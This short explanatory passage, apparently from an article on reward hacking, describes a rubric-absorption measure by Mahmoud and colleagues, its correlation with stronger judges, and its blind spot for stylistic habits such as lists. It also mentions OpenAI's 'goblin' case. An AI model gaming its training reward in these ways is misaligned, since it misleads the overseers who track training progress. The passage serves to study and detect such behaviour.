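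Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how probable the same answers are without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities get closer. In their four training runs, the measure's correlation with the stronger judges' scores was 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, around when the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

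These checks can miss a stylistic habit. If both judges favor lists, a model can use more and more of them without the two scores diverging. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure shows whether a model has absorbed its rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric rewards the wrong style. OpenAI says the goblins did not show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. Instead, users complained about ChatGPT's manner, and a researcher remembered seeing the word "goblin."
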